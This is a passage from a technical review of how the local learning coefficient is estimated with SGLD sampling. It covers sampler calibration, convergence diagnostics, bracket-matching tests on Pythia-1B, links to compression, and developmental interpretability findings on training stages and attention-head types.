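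That may be right, but the formula can produce the same pattern even if the true LLC doesn't change. Suppose 100 directions start with curvature 0.1, and later ten have curvature 2 and the other 90 have curvature 0.001. The trace doubles from 10 to about 20. At their sampler settings, the estimate falls from about 19 to 5, while the true LLC stays at 50.

Grokking studies also differ in how they choose their settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tunes the step size, γ and number of steps for numerical stability, and lists the values for each experiment. Stability is a weak requirement, because the estimates in the table above range from 315 to 2,087 even though every step size is stable.

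### How researchers calibrate the sampler

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a more thorough procedure in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. Each transformer's training problems came from a fixed set of tasks, and the size of this set varied between transformers. The main architecture had 2.65 million parameters.

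They tried a grid of step sizes and values of nβ on a sample of networks and training stages, using 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws. They looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changed. Within that range they chose the largest nβ, to get closer to Watanabe's value, and then the largest step size, to shorten the chains. The final settings were nβ = 30, γ = 0.01, a step size of 0.00005 and batches of 1,024. For each estimate they ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain.

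Looking for a plateau is a sensible way to avoid large numerical errors, but the estimate can plateau at the wrong value. In the example network, increasing the step size tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, raises the estimate by only 7%, from 501 to 538. A user might reasonably call this a plateau, but the true LLC is 1,000. The plateau appears because the sampler has settled along the steep directions and the shallow ones contribute little.

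The published settings also show how often chain length restricts the sampler more than γ does.

| Experiment | γ | Step size | Steps per chain | Pull with a similar effect to the chain's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks with about a million parameters | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 400 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 5 |
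| Cullen and colleagues | 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 700 | 14 |

The last number in every row is larger than γ, so weakening the pull further would change little unless the chains also became longer. This does not make all four sets of estimates bad, because the pull matters less when nβ is large. In the linear networks nβ was about 72,000, so even slight curvature could outweigh a pull of 400. With an nβ of 30, a direction needs far more curvature to outweigh the pull.

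Carroll and colleagues also estimate the LLC throughout training, at checkpoints that may not be minima. They point out that the estimator is still well defined there, and that careful calibration, particularly of γ, gives stable results. But a stable result may not be an LLC. In the example with b = 0.2, a perfect sampler would return −1.5 every time, and an LLC cannot be negative.

### What the diagnostics can detect

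A loss trace, which plots the loss along the chain, shows sudden spikes, steady drift and chains that fall below their starting loss, but it can easily miss slow spreading in shallow directions. In the example network with γ = 0.01 and a = 100, running 1,000 steps of size 0.0001 and discarding the first half gives an estimate of about 504, while a perfect sampler would return 954. The average excess loss drifts upwards by only about 1.2% during the recorded half, and random fluctuations of about 4% would hide this in a plot. The shallow directions would need about 270,000 steps to get 95% of the way to their final contribution.

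Carroll and colleagues checked for drift in two ways. The Geweke diagnostic compares the average over the first 10% of the recorded chain with the average over the last 50%, relative to the statistical uncertainty. Values between −2 and 2 are usually considered acceptable, but most of their chains scored well outside this range. They judged the diagnostic too sensitive to tiny trends and relied more on the percentage difference between the two averages, which was below 1% for 16 of the 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22.

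A 1% drift would be harmless if it were about to stop, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it is. The example chain would score about 0.8% on this measure, on average, although its estimate still has to almost double. Although the Geweke values didn't indicate how much further the loss would rise, they were evidence that the chains had not settled.

Running several chains shows how much the estimate varies by chance and can expose a chain that has escaped or diverged. Carroll and colleagues also computed R-hat, for which they cite thresholds of 1.1 or 1.2. But all LLC chains start from the same weights and run for the same time. If they are all too short, they will have spread by about the same amount, so their average losses will be similar and R-hat will be close to 1. Starting the chains from scattered points would make R-hat more informative, but it would be hard to choose points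 that are far apart and still in the right neighbourhood.

A low acceptance rate is a sign that the steps are too large. Lau and colleagues recommend calculating the rate on about one step in twenty. Their formula is for an algorithm whose noise has twice the variance of their sampler's at the same step size, so users of their sampler need to enter half their actual step size. A good acceptance rate doesn't show whether the chain is long enough, because shrinking the steps always raises the rate eventually, and a chain that barely moves has a rate of almost 100%.

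These checks would not show that γ is too strong, even in combination. A chain can sample its target perfectly, with a flat trace, an R-hat of 1 and high acceptance, even when the pull from γ has removed half of the directions from the estimate.

### Do fixed settings make comparisons fair?

Carroll and colleagues call their settings a compromise and use them for every network to allow a fair comparison, even if some checkpoints have not fully converged. Lau and colleagues do the same with ResNet18, calibrating once for each set of experiments and using those settings for every training run and checkpoint. Fixed settings prevent a researcher from creating a difference by tuning the sampler more favorably for one network than for another, but they don't ensure that the sampler behaves the same way on every network.

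Consider network A, with 1,000 directions of curvature 1, and network B, with 1,400 directions of curvature 0.01. Their true LLCs are 500 and 700. With nβ = 100, a perfect sampler would return these estimates:

| γ | Network A | Network B | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 693 | B |
| 0.1 | 500 | 636 | B |
| 1 | 495 | 350 | A |
| 10 | 455 | 64 | A |

The order of the two networks reverses at a γ of about 0.4. Every row uses the same settings for both networks, but the order is wrong in the last two rows.

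The same effect can produce a false trend while a single network trains. Suppose training reduces the curvature of 1,000 directions from 0.1 to 0.01 without making any of them flat. The true LLC stays at 500, but with nβ = 100 and γ = 1 the estimate falls from 455 to 250. A researcher might conclude that the network had become much simpler.

Fixed step sizes and chain lengths cause similar problems. When Lau and colleagues used one step size for all the linear networks in a size class, acceptance rates varied between networks, and they warn that low rates may indicate poor estimates. With ResNet18, they removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand. They report that these were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. If such cases were more common, removing only the negative estimates would raise the average.

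In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the least converged chains were at the final checkpoints of the networks trained on few tasks. The main comparison uses these checkpoints to test whether networks that memorise a few tasks have lower LLCs than one that learns a general method. If the loss in those chains was still rising, the LLC estimates for these networks were too low, which would favour the expected result.

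The quadratic formula guarantees the right order in some cases. One is when network A's k-th largest curvature is at least as large as network B's for every k, counting missing curvatures as zero. A's true LLC is then at least as high as B's, and so is its estimate for every γ and nβ. If wider networks contain the same mix of curvatures in larger numbers, the estimate will also grow in proportion to the true LLC.

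The estimates also rank networks correctly if the pull is weak enough relative to the curvature. When every non-zero curvature is at least nine times γ/nβ, each estimate is between 90% and 100% of the true value, so two networks whose true LLCs differ by more than about 11% stay in the right order. These guarantees assume that the loss is quadratic, the sampling is accurate and the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss.

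A researcher can test a comparison by repeating it with different values of γ, nβ and chain length. If the order reverses, at least one of the settings gives the wrong order. If it doesn't, the result is more credible but could still be wrong. For networks A and B, for example, every value of γ from 1 to 10 gives the wrong order. Ji and colleagues' approach is more informative for parts of a network small enough to analyse directly. They calculate the curvatures and use them to work out the quadratic part of the estimate at any setting, without running a sampler.

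## What do the chains measure in language models?

In Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, SGLD chains at standard settings move so far from the trained weights that their output is better understood as the network's response to large random damage than as an LLC. Estimates for language models still track some changes during training, including changes in how well the models withstand compression.

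### LLC estimates and compression

Pythia is a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, with public checkpoints from throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLCs of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by 0.5.

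Their main method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. Theory suggests a link with the LLC because rounding is safe only if the rounded weights stay in the low-loss region, and a higher LLC makes that region smaller. By comparing volumes, they estimate the number of bits needed per weight as

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε the tolerated rise in loss.

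For each model, they found a range of checkpoints over which the number of rounding levels needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits explained at least 98% of the variation within those ranges, but they excluded the other checkpoints. Other ways of changing the weights gave less regular results.

| Change to the weights | What happened as the estimated LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values tuned to minimise the loss | Models needed more levels, in a straight line over part of training |
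| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Models needed more levels, but straight lines fitted less well |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Models mostly became harder to compress, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Models mostly tolerated less noise |
| Equal noise on every weight | No simple relation |
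| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues call the straight lines an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale. The 98% makes this check look stronger than it is, because in most of the models both quantities rise steadily during training. They acknowledge that the curves look much the same when plotted against training steps instead of the LLC. Many other quantities that rise smoothly during training would probably fit about as well.

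The size of the effect also doesn't match the formula. In a model with a billion weights, raising the LLC by 100 should add only 0.0000001 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5. Even going from 16 rounding levels to 18 adds 0.17 bits per weight. The experiments therefore support the predicted direction of the relationship but not its size.

### Why the estimates are only in the hundreds

Urdshals and colleagues report learning coefficient estimates on the order of hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they describe these values as unrealistic. Watanabe's temperature, the only one with a theoretical justification, didn't give stable estimates, so they set nβ to 30. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, assuming that the temperature doesn't distort those comparisons.

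The low nβ largely explains the small values, because the estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). With nβ = 30, an estimate can't exceed about 325 unless the chain makes the model worse than uniform guessing.

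If the true LLC were a million, the chain would have to raise the loss by 33,000 nats at this setting to estimate it correctly. If the loss rose by only 0.1 nats, nβ would have to be ten million to give the same estimate.

Dividing an LLC estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss during sampling. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by 3.3 nats on average, nearly seven times the rise the researchers tolerated when compressing the models. The sampled networks must have been far worse than the trained one, although the LLC is supposed to describe networks that are almost as good.

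### A test on matching brackets

Ji and colleagues measured directly how far the chains move in Pythia-1B. They used strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to predict the next closing bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". At the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction is correct at only 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too.

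The model has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which are blocks that process each position separately. Ji and colleagues intervened on the network and identified 26 of these 144 components as the circuit that performs the task. In one test, they removed the information about unclosed brackets from the early layers, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left accuracy at about 60%. These experiments used no LLC estimates, so they gave an independent account of how the model works to compare with its geometry.

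They then ran plain SGLD with settings from the standard software library for LLC estimation (γ = 100, batches of eight strings and chains of 160 steps). They sampled five individual components and the full model at each of four checkpoints, running two chains for each of the 24 cases.

A chain counted as staying near the trained network if its final weights kept the predictions within a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the trained model's, the loss within 0.1 nats and the accuracy within two percentage points. The last row of the table shows a much stronger pull, γ = 1,000,000, with a step size of 0.0000001.

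| Setting | Movement, in multiples of a typical weight | Chains that stayed near | Full model's loss on brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, before sampling | – | – | 1.38 |
| nβ = 636, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| nβ = 636, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| nβ = 1,700, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| nβ = 1,700, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
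| Very strong pull | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Depending on the setting, 21 to 24 of the 24 LLC estimates were negative. With the smaller step size, the median was −172 at nβ = 636 and −544 at nβ = 1,700. Pythia's training never minimised the loss on brackets, so the chains started away from a minimum of that loss and moved to weights that did better on the task, in effect fine-tuning the model. With the larger step size, the chains for the full model and the MLPs diverged.

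### How far noise carries a weight

Most of the movement follows from the step size η and the number of steps s. Each step's noise has variance η, and over s steps these variances add up to ηs, so the typical movement is

√(step size × number of steps) = √(ηs)

With a step size of 0.00001 and 160 steps, this is √0.0016 = 0.04. The reported movements imply that a typical weight in the tested parts is about 0.013, so the noise is about three times as large as a typical weight. With the larger step size, the formula gives 0.126, but the pull reduces the movement to about 0.09, which is about seven times a typical weight.

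A longer chain would move further, but at γ = 100 even a weight that doesn't affect the loss eventually spreads to a standard deviation of only 1/√100 = 0.1. The target distribution is therefore part of the problem, as well as the sampler.

Ji and colleagues also report that the gradient's contribution to a step was at most 0.4% as large as the noise. This is weaker evidence than the movement itself, because the ratio falls towards zero in any Langevin sampler as the steps shrink. The noise in a step is proportional to √η, while the gradient's contribution is proportional to η. In the earlier Gaussian example, the ratio was about 1% at the step size that brought SGLD's variance within 1% of the truth. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way can have a large effect over many steps, and here it lowered the full model's loss despite the noise.

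A strong enough pull toward the trained weights holds the chain in place, but γ has to be about 700,000 to keep the movement to 5% of a typical weight. At that strength, with nβ = 636, a direction needs a curvature of 1,100 to contribute even half of its proper share to the estimate. The loss hardly affects where the chain goes, so the samples are essentially random draws from the Gaussian around the trained weights.

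Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning the chain can't solve the problem. Their SGLD tests don't quite establish this, because they didn't try preconditioning or an nβ above 1,700. In theory, a very large nβ would let the loss itself keep the chain near the trained network, but this would be difficult in practice. When they ran a sampler with an accept-reject step on seven components, most of its failures to converge came at an nβ of 100,000 or more, or when they let the weights move furthest.

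### Drawing only nearby networks

Ji and colleagues replaced the chain with independent random draws and threw away any whose predictions differed too much from the trained model's, again measured by KL divergence. For the 26 circuit components and seven others, they moved the weights both ways along 128 random directions. When each weight moved by about 2.5% of its typical size, all the draws stayed within the limits for 99.96% of component-checkpoint combinations. When the weights moved by 20%, this was true for only 52%.

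These draws come from a Gaussian rather than the distribution that defines the LLC estimate. The researchers corrected for this with importance weights, which weight each draw in proportion to exp(−nβK), where K is its KL divergence. Suppose nβ is 1,000 and two draws have K = 0.001 and K = 0.002. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the weighted average of K is 0.00127. Multiplying by nβ gives an LLC estimate of 1.27, compared with 1.5 without the weights.

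The correction fails when a few draws carry almost all the weight. It passed the researchers' checks in 55% of the settings, but the weighted samples in those settings still followed nearly the same Gaussian as the original draws. Samples from a chain under a very strong pull do too, so this method alone doesn't get much closer to the LLC. Its advantage is that the researchers know exactly what they have measured.

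For larger values of nβ, they used the Fisher matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence and so describes the curvature in every direction. For one attention head with 2.1 million weights, the matrix has 4.4 trillion entries. Without writing it out, they repeatedly multiplied random vectors by it and used the results to estimate the Fisher spectrum, which is how many directions have each amount of curvature. They then put the spectrum into the quadratic formula for each of the 144 components at each of the 154 checkpoints.

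Near the trained weights, curvature accounts for almost all of the KL divergence. When the weights moved by 2.5% of their typical size, the average KL divergence was within 0.04% of the quadratic prediction. When they moved by 40%, the difference was about 10%. An LLC estimate confined to the region near the trained weights therefore adds almost nothing to the information in the Fisher matrix.

These averages don't rule out a few directions in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance. Such directions would barely change an average over random movements, which steep directions dominate, but they can still affect the true LLC.

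The spectrum also shows that these components have no obvious single value to estimate. In theory, the estimate levels off at the LLC as nβ grows relative to γ. Here it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in this ratio from 10,000 to 1,000,000 (with each weight measured relative to its typical size), then by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two tenfold increases. As the ratio grew, the estimate included directions with less and less curvature, so it depends heavily on the settings even without sampling error.

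### What the curvature follows during training

Ji and colleagues next asked whether changes in a component's curvature coincide with changes in its importance. They measured importance by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. For each component, they ranked the changes in both quantities between neighbouring checkpoints and correlated the ranks, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

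For the Fisher trace, or total curvature, the median of these partial correlations was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation. The values were similar on a new set of bracket strings. However, pairing each component's trace with the typical importance of all the components gave almost the same median, 0.50, while pairing it with the importance of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. The trace is therefore a better guide to when the whole model is changing than to which component is changing.

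A component's trace often changes because other parts of the network change. The researchers built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and some from the next. On average, they attributed 44% of the change to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and only 21% to the component's own weights. Late in training the traces rose, even though the changes in the components' own weights would have lowered them. So a rising estimate for one attention head is poor evidence that the head itself has been learning.

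The quadratic estimate at a large nβ counts curved directions instead of summing their curvatures (the trace), and it is more specific to each component. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own importance and only 0.13 with the typical importance. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own importance was 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already curved. Such a change raises the trace without changing the count.

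The results also depend on the data and on how the researchers measure distance. At the final checkpoint, they estimated LLCs with an accept-reject sampler that passed its convergence checks for every component. The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

| Size of the random movements | Correlation with importance, bracket strings | Correlation with importance, natural text |
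|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the typical weight in each matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Equal for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The true LLC doesn't depend on the units we use for the weights, but these estimates clearly do. The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, versus 5,493 in the bracket strings, and the researchers had identified the circuit only on bracket strings.

### Why large random changes can carry a signal

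The chains can still be informative when they move far from the trained network. Adding strong noise to one attention head raises the loss a lot if the model depends on that head, and hardly changes it otherwise. A chain that samples only the head's weights does something similar, except that the noise builds up at every step and the gradient partly undoes its effect.

Ji and colleagues had earlier run such chains on every component at every checkpoint, with nβ = 1.77 and almost no pull. In the cases they checked, the weights moved by nearly five times their typical size. Sampling the full model at the end of training raised its loss on brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.8 expected from uniform guessing. When the chain ran without the gradient, the loss rose to 11.59.

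For the full model, most of the variation in the estimate came from the model's own loss falling during training. The estimate is nβ(L̄ − L), where L is the trained model's loss and L̄ is the average loss along the chain. When noise raises every checkpoint to about the same loss, L̄ stays roughly constant, so the estimate rises whenever L falls. Across training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with −L. Treating L̄ as a constant explained 92% of their variation over all of training and 49% after step 2,000.

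As the model trained, it learned to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was. The estimates for individual components followed the growth of this representation with a median correlation of 0.75, which fell to 0.46 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The more usual intervention, setting a component's output to zero, gave a correlation of only 0.15 even without these adjustments, so the chains measured something that this intervention missed.

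The timing was much less precise. Changes in the estimates between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02 with changes in the representation. This is a reason to be cautious about the compression results, which come from the same kind of comparison over long stretches of training. Urdshals and colleagues didn't report whether small changes in the LLC coincide with small changes in compressibility.

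The estimates from these damaging chains also had a correlation of only −0.07 with the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature. After accounting for the trace, the researchers found a median correlation of 0.50 between the estimates and the rise in loss beyond the quadratic prediction. So the estimates reflect the effect of large changes to the weights, which the shape of the loss close to the trained network doesn't determine.

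The absolute size of the estimates means little, because the chains were still drifting when sampling ended. In 90.5% of the cases, the average loss was higher in the second half of the recorded samples than in the first. Leaving out the early steps typically raised an estimate by 89% but hardly changed how the components ranked. Cai suggests calling such results finite-scale responses and reserving the name LLC for results from a converged chain at a true minimum.

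Something similar may explain part of the link between the LLC and compression. The estimates of Urdshals and colleagues also imply large rises in loss, so they may partly be upside-down learning curves too. The simplest version of this explanation is that the chains only measure sensitivity to random noise. The estimates should then be clearly related to how much equal noise the models tolerate, but Urdshals and colleagues didn't find a clear relation. Running the same chains without the gradient would show how much of the link comes from noise alone.

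### How far the bracket test carries over

Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task, with short chains and small batches. Their settings differ from those in much of the published work on language models. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned version of SGLD, γ = 300, batches of 32 texts and chains of 100 or 200 steps. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also uses γ = 300 and nβ = 30, with batches of 16.

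The negative estimates are the result least likely to carry over to Pythia. Its training minimised the loss on ordinary text, so a chain that samples with that loss starts much closer to a minimum. As expected, the estimates in the compression study were positive.

The large movements are more likely to carry over. Preconditioning made Hitchcock and Hoogland's estimates more stable, but it doesn't change the distribution a chain is meant to sample. With γ = 300, a weight that doesn't affect the loss should spread to a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. This spread is roughly two to four times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, depending on the component and checkpoint. To keep it within 5% of a typical weight's size, γ would have to be more than 2,000 times as large.

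Researchers have also begun to use these samples for other purposes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) draws them from Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model trained to score answers, to calculate susceptibilities, which measure how averages over the samples respond to small changes in the data. A susceptibility could be useful even if the samples lie far from the trained network, for instance if it correctly predicts what happens when the researchers change the training data. But if the samples are that far away, it describes a population of heavily altered networks, and only testing such predictions can show whether it also applies to the trained one.

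## Which findings of developmental interpretability survive these doubts?

Developmental interpretability tries to explain a neural network by studying how it changes during training. Researchers estimate the LLC at successive checkpoints and treat rises, falls and plateaus in these estimates as signs that the network has started or finished learning something. The best-supported findings are those that other measurements confirm, such as the order in which a small transformer acquires a few skills and the division of its attention heads into types. Claims about the size of an LLC, or about when a change should happen, have much weaker support.

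### What each claim requires of the estimate

| Claim | What the sampler must get right | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A network's LLC is 7,680 | The absolute value | Any bias |
| Network A has a higher LLC than network B | The order | Biases that differ between networks |
| The LLC stopped rising at step 900 | The direction of change between nearby checkpoints | Changes in curvature that look like changes in the LLC |
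| Two inputs depend on the same weights | Which losses rise and fall together across draws | Draws too far from the trained network to describe it |

Claims about changes over time look fairly safe from a constant percentage error, which leaves a plateau in the same place. However, curvature also affects the estimates, so the estimated LLC can stay flat while the true LLC rises if falling curvature cancels the increase. A plateau is therefore a reason to look for other evidence of a change.

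The order can also be wrong when the results look smooth and sensible. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* estimates the LLC of polynomials fitted to inputs from intervals of different widths. The estimates were below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. This is probably because high powers of small inputs are so tiny that the loss hardly rises when their coefficients change, and the sampler misses those directions. The paper's explanation, that different polynomials can agree on a limited interval, can't be right because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

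Predicting when a network will change is harder still. Under the free energy formula, the posterior moves from a simple solution to a more accurate one roughly when n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If the LLCs differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01, the switch comes at about 55,000 examples. If sampling recovered only a tenth of the LLC difference, the predicted switch would come at about 4,200.

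The same 2025 paper tests whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the waiting time varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but a straight line fitted the data poorly. With 60 toy models of superposition, even the direction of the slope depended on how the author detected transitions.

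### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about three million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000. They smoothed each LLC curve, marked its plateaus as boundaries, and then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure. Both curves gave five stages. These are the stages of the language model:

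| Training steps | Evidence from other measurements |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions come closest to the frequencies of token pairs around the end of the stage |
| 900–6,500 | The model starts to rely on token positions and gets better at common three- and four-token phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads learn to continue repeated sequences, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
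| 17,000–50,000 | No matching change found |

The match is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the stages cover the whole of training and every change must fall inside one of them. Only changes that start or finish near a boundary support the division. The token-pair result fits well, but the growth of attention to the previous token fits less neatly, because some heads show it before step 6,500 and the two important ones continue to develop after step 8,500. The researchers also searched for suitable measurements after drawing the boundaries. However, they found similar stages when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

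We could see most of these changes without the LLC. Earlier researchers had already found the circuit that continues repeated sequences when they studied attention patterns and how much the model benefits from context. The advantage of the LLC is that it can help researchers decide where to look before anyone knows what the model is learning.

The regression model predicts a number from examples in its input. It ignores the examples at first, then learns to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, the estimated LLC falls sharply while predictions on typical inputs keep improving. Many weights in the last normalisation layer shrink to zero over the same period, and the model gets worse at handling unusually large inputs. The fifth stage again has no matching change.

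This long fall is useful evidence about what the chains measure. In Pythia-1B, the full-model estimates were largely an upside-down copy of the learning curve. Such a copy would rise as the model improves, so it can't explain this fall. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking weights make the output insensitive to many other parameters, which would lower the true LLC. The estimate could also have fallen because some directions became less curved without becoming flat.

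The absolute values mean as little here as in Pythia. With nβ at about 22 and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, even uniform guessing would give an estimate of at most about 185, but the LLC of a model this size could be as high as 1.5 million.

### Types of attention head

Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC curve for each of the 16 attention heads in the same language model. To classify the heads independently, they replaced each head's output with its average and checked which predictions worsened most. Two heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, and two, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. The other 11 mostly store common phrases, including ones with gaps, such as "neither … nor".

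Standard clustering algorithms grouped the curves the same way. A random assignment with the same group sizes in each layer would reproduce this division about once in 4,700 attempts. A chance match is more likely than that figure suggests, because the researchers could choose the algorithm and the number of clusters. Still, this is good evidence that heads with different jobs have differently shaped curves. In the second layer, heads that stored more phrases also tended to have higher final estimates.

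The researchers also tested predictions based on the estimates by other means. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLC estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. When the researchers disabled that head, the model's predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters.

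Another prediction concerned a second-layer head that matches opening and closing brackets. Changes in the LLC curves led the researchers to suspect that some first-layer heads had switched from predicting simple phrases to passing information to second-layer heads. When they blocked only the signal from those first-layer heads to the bracket-matching head, predictions of nested brackets got worse from about the expected point in training. By the end of training, the block hardly affected predictions of simple brackets.

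Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' LLCs but not their values. Even the order requires caution, because changes elsewhere in the network may shape a head's LLC curve, as they did in Pythia-1B. The curve can therefore help identify a head's type, but it may not show when that head itself was learning.

### A general method that gives way to memorisation

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from a fixed set. A transformer can solve these tasks with ridge regression, a general formula that also works on new tasks, or it can memorise the set and work out which task it has been given. When the set contained 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and later switched to memorisation.

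The evidence that the transformers move towards ridge regression and then away from it during training doesn't depend on LLC estimates. Their loss on new tasks falls and then rises again. When the researchers reduced the transformers' predictions to two dimensions, the training paths also bent towards ridge regression before turning away. Those two dimensions capture only 27.5% of the variation, but the loss supports the same account, and other researchers had already reported the effect.

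Carroll and colleagues use the LLC only in their explanation. They propose that memorisation has a lower loss than ridge regression but, once there are enough tasks, also a higher LLC, so training would favour ridge regression first and memorisation later. To test this, they estimated the LLC of fully trained transformers. The estimates for memorising transformers rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where ridge regression began to appear as a temporary solution.

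The general trend is believable because memorising more tasks should require more precisely set weights. The crossing point is less certain, because the chains for networks trained on few tasks were the least converged and longer chains might have moved it. The estimates also levelled off above 32 tasks, which the researchers didn't expect.

The theory has a further difficulty. With 362 or more tasks, the transformers reached ridge regression and stayed there, but according to the free energy formula, the posterior should always switch to the more accurate solution eventually. The researchers suggest that the transformers may have been too small or trained too briefly, or that ordinary training may differ from Bayesian learning here, but they leave the question open.

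### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese.

The researchers identified these phases from the agent's probabilities of moving in each direction, so the phases don't depend on the LLC. They could also exactly calculate the regret, which is the difference between the best possible average return and the agent's own. At each transition, the regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose. Across 25 runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. If the estimates were normally distributed, a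 random estimate from the second or third phase would exceed a random estimate from the previous phase about 98% of the time.

The order of the estimates is therefore clear, but we don't know what explains it. The sampler might degrade every checkpoint to about the same level of performance, as in Pythia-1B, and the estimates would then rise only because the checkpoints' regret falls.

There is some evidence that the estimate did more than track regret. Late in the third phase, it gradually fell in every run, although the agent's behaviour and regret hardly changed. The researchers could test this directly by repeating the sampling without the gradient. They could also check whether the second drop in regret is about twice the first, as it would be if the estimate only tracked regret, since the second rise in the estimate is about twice the first.

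The sequence of phases isn't universal either. The researchers chose the settings for the 25 runs because those settings most often produced two transitions. With a slightly weaker incentive to finish quickly, the agent skipped the middle phase.

### Other measurements from the same chains

SGLD chains can also show which training examples depend on the same weights. Suppose that across three sampled networks the loss on example A is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the loss on B is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the loss on C is always 0.8. A and B respond to the same changes in the weights, while C is unaffected. The covariance between the losses measures this, and is 0.027 for A and B and zero for A and C.

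In Bayesian terms, covariances predict the effect of changing the data. Give example i a little extra weight h, which multiplies the posterior density by exp(−hℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. The posterior average of any quantity φ then changes at the rate

dE[φ]/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

A Bayesian influence function applies this formula to the loss on a test example to estimate how much a training example helps or harms that prediction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) checks these estimates against networks retrained on different data. This is a strong kind of test because a method that predicts the results of retraining is useful even if its samples don't come from the posterior.

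The loss kernel is the full table of covariances between examples, which researchers use to measure similarity. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel separated the tasks in an artificial problem and grouped photographs much as WordNet, a dictionary of related concepts, does. This use only requires the sampler to disturb the network consistently. But plain random noise might also group similar photographs together, so a comparison with such noise would show whether the sampler contributes anything.

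Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities (responses to small changes in the data) for single components, and used them to separate induction heads from phrase-storing heads in a small language model. The results agree with known head types, which supports this use, but a susceptibility can be read as the posterior's actual response only if the samples are accurate.

A biased sampler doesn't necessarily ruin these measurements. If it doubled the variance of the weights in every direction, the covariances between approximately linear losses would all double, and their ranking would stay the same. But real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so it can make two examples look more closely related than they are.

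### Cheaper measures

Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one high-end GPU to estimate the language model's LLC curve, though using fewer chains cut this to about two hours on Google's TPUs for later runs. Measures that need less compute give some of the same information.

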